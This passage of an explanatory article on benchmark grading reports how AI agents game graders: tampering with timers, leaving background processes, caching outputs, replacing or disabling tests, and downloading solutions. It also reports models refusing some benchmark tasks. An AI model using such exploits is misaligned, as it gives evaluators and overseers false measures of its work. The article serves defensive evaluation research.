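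Tasks that share grading code often share weaknesses, so the fixers also share repairs. Each fixer can add a general defence, such as a check that nobody has altered the timer, to a common store. The fixers for other tasks then adapt it to their own graders before the attacks resume. On KernelBench, where the goal is to write faster programs for graphics processors, fixers for 45 tasks contributed to the store. The final grader for the first task used repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own fixer.

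### KernelBench: a grader that rejected everyone

All the KernelBench tasks in this study use the same grader, so Zhong and colleagues tested the repairs on one of them. They collected 15 attack strategies from public reports and had models carry them out, which gave 133 known attacks. They also collected attacks that the models devised without hints, and honest solutions. None of the attackers could see the grader. The table gives the share of each that passed, first for Gemini 3.1 Pro and then for Claude Opus 4.7:

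| Grader | Known attacks | Attacks without hints | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% / 44% | 76% / 61% | 98% / 90% |
| Round 5, unadjusted | 5% / 15% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| Round 5, two defences relaxed | 41% / 15% | 61% / 2% | 98% / 92% |
| Final, unadjusted | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Final, two defences relaxed | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 98% / 92% |

The unadjusted final grader stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had used the reference solution in place of a solver agent. One repair disabled parts of Python that are needed to load custom graphics code the way the task's instructions demonstrate. The reference solution doesn't load code that way, so it still passed. A second defence ran every timed measurement in a new thread to catch work hidden in the background, but this broke honest programs that set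 up their own link to a maths library once and then reused it.

In round 11, a fixer happened to test an honest solution of its own, noticed the first fault and narrowed the defence. After that, 94% of Gemini's honest solutions passed, but only 22% of Opus's did. Two rounds later, the fixer undid the correction by copying the broad version back from the common store, which shows that sharing repairs can also spread mistakes.

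After the loop, Zhong and colleagues showed the fixer the grader and one honest solution that had failed, and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. This relaxed both defences without letting any of the test attacks back in. The reported fall from 62% to 0%, with honest solutions still passing, is for this adjusted grader. When the same adjustment was made to the round 5 grader, 61% of Gemini's attacks without hints succeeded again, so much of that grader's apparent security had come from rejecting everything.

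A grader can still have weaknesses when the rate is 0%. Zhong and colleagues scored the same stored submissions against every version of the grader, reasoning that attackers who never saw it would have submitted the same work each time. The hacker inside the loop, which could read the grader, was still finding new exploits when the run ended.

### Terminal-Bench: fewer attacks, fewer honest passes

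On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues used an agent as the solver, so the fixer couldn't rely on a single reference solution. Without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks succeeded 39% of the time before hardening and 17% after. Honest attempts by the same model passed 76.1% of the time before hardening and 65.2% after. If all the earlier passes were correct, the repairs rejected about one honest solution in seven.

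One task asks the agent to debug a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Agents had cheated by making the program report that its calculation had settled on an answer. The fixer added tests that compared the program's intermediate results with a reference. The tests stopped the cheating but also rejected solutions that changed what the model optimises, for example by adding a standard penalty on large coefficients.

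A single honest attempt will usually miss a loss like this. If a repair rejects 3% of honest solutions, the attempt has a 97% chance of not revealing the problem. After five such repairs, 14% of honest solutions would fail (1 − 0.97⁵), which is about the loss that Zhong and colleagues measured.

They also ran the loop with one feature removed at a time. The figures for the original graders combine several sets of runs, so they differ slightly from those above:

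| Version | Attacks without hints | Known attacks | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original graders | 42.3% | 51.6% | 79.2% |
| Full loop | 16.9% | 39.5% | 64.8% |
| No sharing between tasks | 24.0% | 45.9% | 72.6% |
| Hacker can't read the grader | 22.3% | 56.2% | 77.0% |

The full loop stopped the most attacks but also rejected honest solutions most often. Hiding the grader from the hacker kept 12 percentage points more of the honest passes than the full loop did, and attacks without hints succeeded only about 5 points more often, which could be chance. But known attacks worked better against these repaired graders than against the originals. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the hacker never tried attacks of this kind, and that the repairs added commands to the grading scripts that they could exploit.

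All eight known attacks tamper with programs or settings that the grader relies on. The most successful one leaves behind a background program that interferes once grading begins. It worked in 87% of attempts before hardening and 73% afterwards. As long as the grader runs in a container that the agent has controlled, the fixer has to foresee every part of the container that the agent might have changed.

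### Moving the grader out of the agent's reach

Zeng and colleagues removed the shared container before starting the loop. Their software runs the reference solution in a throwaway container and lists the files that the solution creates or changes. After an agent finishes, the harness copies only the agent's versions of those files into a clean container and runs the grader there.

In the log task, only *errors.csv* would move from the agent's environment to the grader's, so an agent could no longer gain anything by replacing the grader's programs. However, the tests would still accept a file with three correct counts and 27 zeros, so they need repair as well.

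The loop then works much as before, except that the fixer can also change the list of files and a repair has to pass three checks. First, a language model reviews the change and rejects it if it weakens a test or alters what the task requires. The software then replays a collection of known honest solutions, all of which must pass. Finally, an agent that has seen neither the reference solution nor the grader attempts the task. If it succeeds, its solution joins the collection for later rounds.

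Zeng and colleagues ran up to 15 rounds on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, using the small model GPT-5.6 Luna, and tested the results with three stronger models, at three attempts per task. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Model | Stage | Honest attempts | Blind attacks | Grader-aware attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| | Separate container | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
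| | After the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 90.5% | 43.5% | 82.4% |
| | Separate container | 91.2% | 19.9% | 89.9% |
| | After the loop | 92.5% | 7.8% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 80.7% | 23.2% | 83.3% |
| | Separate container | 81.4% | 19.9% | 78.4% |
| | After the loop | 79.1% | 8.2% | 40.2% |

Separation alone more than halved the success of blind attacks by Opus and Sol. It did little against attackers who could read the grader, because they could look for gaps in the tests. The loop closed some of those gaps, but Opus 5 still gamed 72% of the tasks at least once in three attempts with access to the grader.

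The pass rate for honest attempts changed by at most about two percentage points after the repairs. Each rate is based on roughly 300 attempts, so a difference of less than about five points could be chance, and the repairs could still have caused a small loss. The pass rate before the repairs also relied on the original grader. If that grader accepted some wrong solutions, a good repair would lower the pass rate without rejecting any correct ones.

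The result was less favourable on SETA, the collection of automatically generated terminal tasks. Over 155 tasks, the success rate of Opus 5's blind attacks fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, but its honest pass rate also fell, from 95.3% to 90.3%. Gemini's honest pass rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%, a drop too large to be chance. On 53 KernelBench tasks, honest pass rates held up and blind attacks almost never succeeded, but Opus 5 still succeeded in 81.1% of grader-aware attacks.

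Separation helps less on KernelBench, because the grader has to run the submitted program to time it. On a task to calculate averages, the fixer blocked five attacks in turn. The fifth was a program that stored its answer and reused it when the timer gave it the same input again. The hacker then failed three times and the loop stopped. Opus 5 later found another way to cheat, by doing the real calculation on the CPU while the grader timed only the GPU.

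### Which parts of the process matter

Zeng and colleagues repeated the Terminal-Bench experiment with parts of the process removed. They also tried a simpler method, in which they collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated task and then made a single repair. All the figures are for attempts by Claude Opus 5:

| Version | Honest attempts | Blind attacks | Grader-aware attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
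| Full process | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Hacker can't read the grader | 93.8% | 25.8% | 91.2% |
| Fixer can't change the list of files | 93.8% | 24.2% | 86.6% |
| Grader stays in the agent's container | 91.2% | 33.3% | 92.8% |
| No replay of known solutions | 87.6% | 9.5% | 65.7% |
| No fresh honest attempt | 91.5% | 9.8% | 73.2% |
| No review of the change | 93.5% | 13.7% | 66.3% |
| None of these three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |
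| Single repair, with checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Single repair, without checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |

The checks on repairs protect honest solutions. Without them, honest passes dropped by 20 points, mostly in the first two rounds. It's harder to say which of the three checks matters most. Removing any one of them changed honest passes by less than four points, probably because the other two caught many of the same mistakes.

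A fresh attempt at a task can reveal problems that rerunning the known solutions does not. In *pytorch-model-cli*, the agent has to write a command-line program that classifies images. A repair shortened the list of files copied into the clean container, and all 11 known solutions still passed. The fresh solver's program failed there because it needed a file that was no longer on the list. The fixer put that file back and kept the rest of the repair.

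With the same checks, the loop left the rate for grader-aware attacks at 63.1% and a single repair left it at 83.3%, so the loop's advantage is about 20 points. In their text, Zeng and colleagues instead compare the loop with a single repair without checks, which left the rate at 72.5% but lowered honest solving by ten points.

Repeated attacks help because a repair can introduce new weaknesses or leave others in place. On a task to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, the hacker first replaced the genuine tests with its own. The fixer stopped copying those files and gave the grader a separate set. The hacker then disabled the function that compared results, and later tampered with its replacement. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases or ended the run early. After the loop, Opus 5 failed in all three grader-aware attempts, whereas it succeeded in all three against the single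 repair, which still relied on a comparison function that the submitted code could change.

The loop's advantage may come partly from extra computing, since it cost about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task and the single repair cost $0.24. Neither figure includes the cost of all the calls to language models that judged attacks and reviewed repairs. Most of the protection against blind attacks came in the early rounds. Opus 5's success rate was 18.3% after two rounds, 13.1% after five and 12.1% at the end. The success rate of grader-aware attacks was still falling in the last five rounds, from 67.0% to 63.1%.

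### Designs that a patch can't fix

BenchJack, the program that attacks whole benchmarks, can also help repair them. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent each successful attack and the list of flaws behind it, had the agent patch the benchmark, and ran BenchJack again. After one round of this on all ten benchmarks, the original attacks almost always failed. But BenchJack found new ones, and the share of tasks it could game fell by more than half on only four benchmarks.

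Those four were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds, BenchJack could game fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. Wang and colleagues summarise this as a fall from nearly 100%, though AgentBench had started at 33%. They don't describe checking whether honest solutions still passed. The unadjusted KernelBench grader also stopped every attack, so these results don't show that the repaired benchmarks still work.

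SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still easy to exploit after the first round of patches. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks' design. If the agent and the grader share a container or a process, a patch can protect one program or file, but the agent can exploit another. They say that the more repairable benchmarks had better isolation from the start, although they also list a lack of isolation among SWE-bench Pro's main flaws.

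In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Zeng and colleagues, the weakness could be repaired only by changing where grading takes place. With the grader in the agent's container, 15 rounds of repair reduced Opus 5's success rate with known attacks from 95.4% to 82.0%. When they also moved the grader to a separate container, the rate fell to 5.2%.

Newer benchmarks can isolate grading from the start. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents 69 long programming projects that an agent completes in stages. After each stage, the harness copies the agent's work to a separate container and rebuilds the program from its source code. The program then runs without permission to change the grade or read the expected outputs.

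Zeng, Liu and Lin attacked their own graders during development. In one attack, a cryptography program stored its outputs and returned them when it received the same inputs again. This made it appear 194 times as fast as the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution, so they changed the grader to vary the inputs on every timed call. Each new check had to stop the attack and still accept the reference solutions. KernelBench used the same test of honest work, and it proved too narrow there. To reduce the risk of rejecting other honest solutions, most of the graders' checks cover only a program's outside behaviour, such as its commands and file formats, so its internal structure can differ from the reference. Experts also looked for unstated requirements in two rounds of review, but Zeng, Liu and Lin acknowledge that some graders may still reject valid work.

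In training, repeated attempts at the same task can help reveal both kinds of error. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading submitted code in a separate environment, having a language model examine the solutions that pass, and looking for nearly identical solutions with different grades. When no attempt passes, another judge considers whether the task is simply hard or its instruction, environment or grader is faulty.

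### When the grader can't see the difference

One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to delete a file securely. Ordinary deletion removes a file's name but may leave its contents on the disk, where someone could recover them. A secure deletion program overwrites the contents several times first. Zhong and colleagues found that no repair to the grader could make this task work, because a container has no access to the underlying disk. The grader runs inside the container, so it can check only that the file is gone, which is true whichever method the agent used.

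The grader could search the agent's command history for the usual deletion program. But an agent could fake that record, and an honest agent that used a different program to overwrite the file would fail.

The error rates show why stricter tests of the final state can't help. If honest and fake work leave exactly the same evidence, the grader must accept both equally often. The share of honest work it accepts, 1 − *a*, then equals the share of fake work it accepts, *b*, so

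***a* + *b* = 1**

Making the grader stricter lowers *b* by exactly as much as it raises *a*. No one can correct the score afterwards either, because the formula for the true score divides by 1 − *a* − *b*, which is zero. The team has to drop the task or rebuild it so that honest and dishonest solutions leave different evidence, for example by giving the agent a virtual disk whose raw contents the grader can read.

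## What does passing both checks guarantee?

Passing both checks guarantees very little about any one task. It means that reviewers found no serious fault and that an exploit agent failed to cheat in the attempts it made. The strength of this evidence depends on who the reviewers were, which agent was used, how many attempts it made, and what the reviewers and agent could see. A score can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the tasks, which neither check covers.

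| Check | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Someone who knows the field can work from the instruction, and the tests appear to match it | Solutions and tricks that the reviewer didn't think of, and anything that changes later |
| Passing reference solution | The task was possible on that day and equipment, and the grader accepts at least one solution | Whether the grader accepts other correct solutions and rejects wrong ones |
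| Failed exploit agent | One model found no way to cheat, in a given number of attempts and with given access to the grader | Other models, further attempts, better-informed attackers and all false fails |
| Audit of the shared harness | The audited version has none of the weaknesses that the audit can detect | New kinds of weakness, faults in individual tasks and later changes to the harness |

A fault can get past all four. In the invented log task, an agent might count the server errors correctly but write *errors.csv* with Windows line endings, and a strict grader would reject the file. The reference solution uses Linux line endings, so it passes. An exploit agent has no reason to submit correct counts, the harness works properly, and the reviewer may never think about line endings.

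Experts reviewed every task in Terminal-Bench 3.0, and each task was run with a leading agent, the reference solution and an agent told to cheat. The team still had to fix 19 tasks for version 4.0.

### What a failed attack shows

Suppose that each attempt to game a task succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

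**upper bound on *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)**

| Failed attempts on a task | Upper bound on the success rate per attempt | Weaknesses found out of 20, if each attempt has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 63% | 5.4 |
| 10 | 26% | 13.0 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 19.9 |

One failed attempt rules out only a weakness that the agent would find in more than 95% of its attempts. The last column is for a hypothetical benchmark in which 20 tasks each have a weakness that the agent finds in 10% of its attempts. The Terminal-Bench team reportedly made one attempt per task for version 2.0. With one attempt per task, the agent would find two of the 20 weaknesses on average and miss the other 18. The team would need 29 attempts on a task to have a 95% chance of finding its weakness.

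The same failures are more informative about the total score. If an agent tries to cheat once on each task and fails every time, its success rates across the tasks are unlikely to add up to more than 3.0 (−ln 0.05), however many tasks there are. In another run of one attempt per task, the same agent would then game at most three tasks on average, which is 3.4 percentage points on a benchmark of 89 tasks. With *n* failures on every task, the limit is 3/*n* tasks.

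Failed attacks can be pooled across tasks only if the attacks failed on every task, so pooling can't be used on the best-known result from hardening. Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 gamed 295 tasks in blind attacks before hardening, and that 201 of these withstood three blind attacks afterwards. Those 201 tasks were selected because the attacks on them failed, so the 603 failures can't be pooled to give an upper bound of 0.5% per attempt. The bound for each task is still 63%.

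Many of the 201 tasks still had weaknesses. When Opus 5 could read the hardened graders, it gamed about 254 of the experiment's 310 tasks within three attempts. Only 56 tasks withstood those attacks, so at least 145 of the 201 must be among the ones it gamed.

### Why one model's failures say little about another's

A model tends to overlook the same things on every attempt because its training and habits stay the same. Suppose half of all models have a 50% chance of finding a certain weakness on each attempt, and the other half never find it. If a team makes ten attempts, each with a different randomly chosen model, all ten fail about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). If the team runs one randomly chosen model ten times, all ten fail about 50% of the time. Ten failures by a single model therefore put an upper bound on that model's success rate, but they are weak evidence that the task has no weakness.

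The bound doesn't apply to a stronger model, as Zeng and colleagues' results for the original Terminal-Bench tasks show. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to game 64 of the 102 tasks in any of three blind attempts. Opus 5 failed on only 13, so it gamed at least 51 of those 64. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns that cheating may become a larger threat if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat.

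Access to the grader can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked each of the 53 hardened KernelBench tasks three times without seeing the grader's code and failed every time, so it would probably game at most one task in a single blind run through all 53. When it had the grader's code, it gamed 48 of them.

### When the model has already seen the answer

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI first suspected it on SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called *edit_only* that the instruction doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had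 risen by slightly less than that in the previous six months.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 knew each task's identifier, description, tests and original fix. It had 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered, and could change its questions, the model's general instructions and the opening words of the model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published:

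| Model | What GPT-5 supplied | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task's identifier and part of a sentence from its description | The exact fix, including the class, the method and the new condition |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The identifier and the subject of the bug report | The file and method, a programmer's comment word for word, and the four lines of code that the fix removed |
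| Gemini 3 Flash | The identifier | Details of the description and the exact fix, with its line numbers |

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, so these examples prove that contamination exists but don't show how much it raises scores. A model that can recite task details when questioned may also not use them in an ordinary run. The *edit_only* case is better evidence of an effect on scores, because the model was working on the task when it used what it remembered.

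Neither check can find contamination, because contamination depends on the model's training data, not on the task. A fix the model remembers from training still repairs the bug, so the pass is correct, but it is no evidence that the model could repair a bug it had never seen. A task that is new to every model when reviewers examine it can also end up in the training data of models released a year later.

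Cutting off the internet prevents only look-ups during a run, which NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* also treats as contamination. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published tasks and honouring canary strings, unique markers that let developers find a benchmark's files and exclude them from training data. It also recommends using tasks that experts write privately. A team may have to drop a task once its solution is public, as the Terminal-Bench team did when it removed two tasks from version 4.0.

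### When the submitter cheats

On many public leaderboards, people run their own agents and submit the results. In a notice on its 2.0 leaderboard, the Terminal-Bench team distinguishes cheating by submitters from reward hacking by a model. A submitter cheats by altering the benchmark to give the agent an advantage, or by giving the agent information about particular tasks.

The notice describes several cases. OpenBlock changed the time limits when it submitted its agent OB-1 to Terminal-Bench 1.0. It said it hadn't known this was cheating, and submitted new results. OB-1 was also found to contain encrypted solutions. The team removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock then apologised publicly. QuantFlow's agent Pilot received each task's tests during set-up. QuantFlow called this an accident, and the team removed the results but invited the company to submit again. ForgeCode's agent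 starts each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it downloaded the solution and put it in that file. The team changed those runs' grades to zero.

No grader can prevent an agent from carrying a correct solution inside its own software, because graders examine only the finished work. The files that agent produces can be identical to those of an agent that worked the solution out. A submitter who runs the harness can also change its settings before the grader starts. Zeng and colleagues describe deliberate leaks by submitters as a separate threat that their hardening doesn't address.

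The Terminal-Bench team therefore turned to evidence about how the agent worked. Submitters must now supply a transcript of every passing run, and an LLM judge checks each one for reward hacking. A run with reward hacking scores zero, and if the submitter cheated, the team immediately removes the whole submission. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings. The team also checks the settings automatically and asks the community to report anything suspicious.

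Transcripts make cheating harder to hide, since reviewers will notice an agent that writes a complete solution without looking at the problem. But a dishonest submitter could edit a transcript or have the agent fake an investigation first. The benchmark team can rule out more of this cheating by doing its own runs of the agent on tasks the submitter has never seen.

### The effect of agent software, time and equipment

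The software that lets a model act can greatly change the model's score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that replacing OpenAI's Codex software with the basic Terminus-2 lowered a model's score by up to 29.9 points. That is far more than the gap between most neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Epoch AI therefore reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent software.

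As with GPT-5.4, most of this difference came from the time limit. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from about 30 points to 5 when Buchanan and colleagues made the limit 32 times as long. The model was mainly slower with Terminus-2, not less able to do the tasks. Under the standard limits, more than half of all failed runs ended because time ran out. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI software to 68% with Claude Code. Some of those runs would have failed anyway, but the score alone doesn't show how many.

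Scores also depend on the memory and processing power available to the agent. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model and agent software on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than when the system stopped any container that exceeded the task's recommended resources. Up to about three times the recommendation, extra resources prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they let agents succeed with methods that were impossible under tighter limits. In one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing several large software packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit, while others write the calculation themselves and need very little.

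Both limits are acceptable, since a tight one rewards economical methods and a generous one rewards agents that make good use of what they have. But two scores are comparable only if they come from the same conditions. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to choose new limits, and gave every task eight hours so that leading models would rarely run out of time.

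Scores vary even when nothing in the set-up changes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) analyzed 60,000 transcripts on SWE-bench Verified, collected from three models and two kinds of agent software. A score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Perfect graders would not remove this variation, so a team also has to run each agent several times.

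### Do the tasks represent the work?

Even with perfect grading, a score describes only the tasks in the benchmark. Suppose an agent can do 90% of debugging tasks and 40% of data-analysis tasks. It scores 65% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, and 80% if four fifths of the tasks are debugging. Both scores are correct, but neither is much use to an employer whose work has a different mix of tasks.

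The checks can change the mix of tasks in a benchmark. A team has to drop or rebuild a task if its grader can't distinguish honest from fake work, as with the secure deletion of a file, so work that is hard to verify tends to disappear. Experiments on hardening have a similar bias. Zeng and colleagues started with 241 SETA tasks that agents had gamed and kept 155. They dropped the rest because the tasks failed a check with the reference solution or because the small model GPT-5.6 Luna couldn't solve them, so the results may not hold for harder tasks.

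Keeping a benchmark useful for ranking models can also make it less representative of everyday work. The Terminal-Bench team removed two tasks from version 4.0 because every recent model it considered solved them in all five attempts, and two more because models refused to do them. Easy tasks don't help distinguish leading models, but they are a large part of most jobs. Refusals would also matter to anyone who needed that work done.

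Internet access creates a similar conflict. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that blocking the internet keeps agents from finding published solutions, but may also remove something they need or would have in real use. CAISI, NIST's AI centre, now runs coding tests fully offline, but lets agents install software and visit approved sites in its cybersecurity tests. Offline coding scores are harder to inflate, but they come from conditions few programmers work under.

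Expert reviewers can help with this if the team asks them whether each task is typical of their work, as GDPval's team did.

### Are incomplete checks worth having?

A critic could argue that checks with so many gaps are worthless, or even harmful if they make people trust a bad score. Terminal-Bench 2.0 passed both checks, but it needed 28 repairs, and agents later gamed at least 13 of its tasks. Poolside found that fixing one weakness in SWE-bench Pro exposed several more layers of reward hacking, and it could not stop the deepest layer by patching the benchmark.

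The checks remove the faults they find and make the remaining ones harder to exploit. The hardening experiment allows a rough estimate of how much this affects an agent's score. Suppose the agent from earlier sections truly does 60% of the tasks and tries to game half of the rest, with a grader that rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 5% of honest but wrong work. Opus 5's blind attacks succeeded about 70% of the time on the original Terminal-Bench tasks, and at that rate the agent would score 69%. After hardening, the attacks succeeded 12% of the time, and the agent would score 57%. If it never cheated, it would score 56%.

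| Agent's behaviour | Original graders | Hardened graders |
|---|---|---|
| Never games the grader | 56% | 56% |
| Tries to game half of the tasks it can't do | 69% | 57% |

This example assumes that hardening the grader doesn't make it reject more honest work. It also uses attack success rates from tasks that a weaker model had already gamed, so on a typical benchmark both the score inflation and the benefit of hardening would be smaller. Still, the checks can be worthwhile even if they miss some weaknesses, because a grader that can be gamed in 12% of attempts can give a far more accurate score than one that can be gamed in 70%.

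The argument is weaker when an agent can try many times. An agent being tested usually gets a few attempts at each task, but an agent in training may get hundreds. An agent that finds a weakness in 10% of its attempts has a 99.5% chance of finding it at least once in 50. Making weaknesses harder to find also offers little protection against one in the shared harness, which an agent has to find only once.

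Unlike reward-hacking checks, expert review also deals with false fails. Under a plausible assumption, OpenAI's reviewers caught more than 80% of the faulty tasks in SWE-bench. But the word "checked" isn't enough reason by itself to trust a score, since it could mean only that one reviewer read the task hurriedly and one attempt at reward hacking failed.

### What a benchmark should publish about its checks

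Readers need enough detail to work out how strong each check was:

| What to publish | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The number of reviewers per task, their expertise and how often they agreed | To judge how many faults they may have missed |
| The models that attacked the tasks and the instructions they received | To see whether the attackers were as capable as the agents on the leaderboard |
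| The number of attempts per task and how many succeeded | To calculate an upper bound on the success rate |
| Whether the attackers could read the grader | To know whether the result covers only blind attacks |
| Every repair, the reason for it, and the pass rate of honest attempts before and after | To see whether the graders have become too strict |
| The version and the date of each check | To match scores to tasks and see which models came later |
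| The time, memory, internet access and agent software behind each score | To compare only scores from the same conditions |

Cohen's kappa is a better measure of reviewers' agreement than a raw percentage because it corrects for agreement by chance. Two reviewers who each flag 10% of the tasks at random would still agree on about 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²).

A useful statement for an invented benchmark of 100 tasks could be as short as this: "We checked version 1.2 in September 2026. Two engineers reviewed each task separately, with a kappa of 0.6. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each made five blind attacks per task and gamed 14 tasks between them. We repaired 12 and removed two, then repeated the attacks on all 98 remaining tasks, and none succeeded. Honest attempts passed 71% of the time before the repairs and 70% after."

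Either model could therefore still succeed in up to 45% of blind attempts on any one task, but the expected number of tasks it would game in a whole run is at most 0.6 (3/5). Nobody tested the graders against an attacker who had read them, or against any model released after September.

Parts of such a record already exist. The Terminal-Bench team publishes a history of changes for each task, its reasons for removing tasks and its decisions on reported faults. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbering every release and recording a digital fingerprint of each task, so that anyone can confirm which version an agent attempted. Evaluators also need a clear record of test conditions. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading transcripts the others had posted.

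NIST also recommends publishing transcripts so that outsiders can look for cheating that the benchmark's own team missed. After someone discovered that agents could find fixes in SWE-bench's project histories, people used the public transcripts to check how much this had affected the leaderboard. A team that wants to keep some tasks secret can publish transcripts for a representative sample, or at least describe its settings and how it reviewed the runs.

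If a team publishes everything, its solutions and working attacks can end up in the training data of later models. NIST suggests sharing solutions only on request or protecting them from automatic collection. A team can treat its successful attacks the same way and still publish how many there were, which models made them and what it changed in response.
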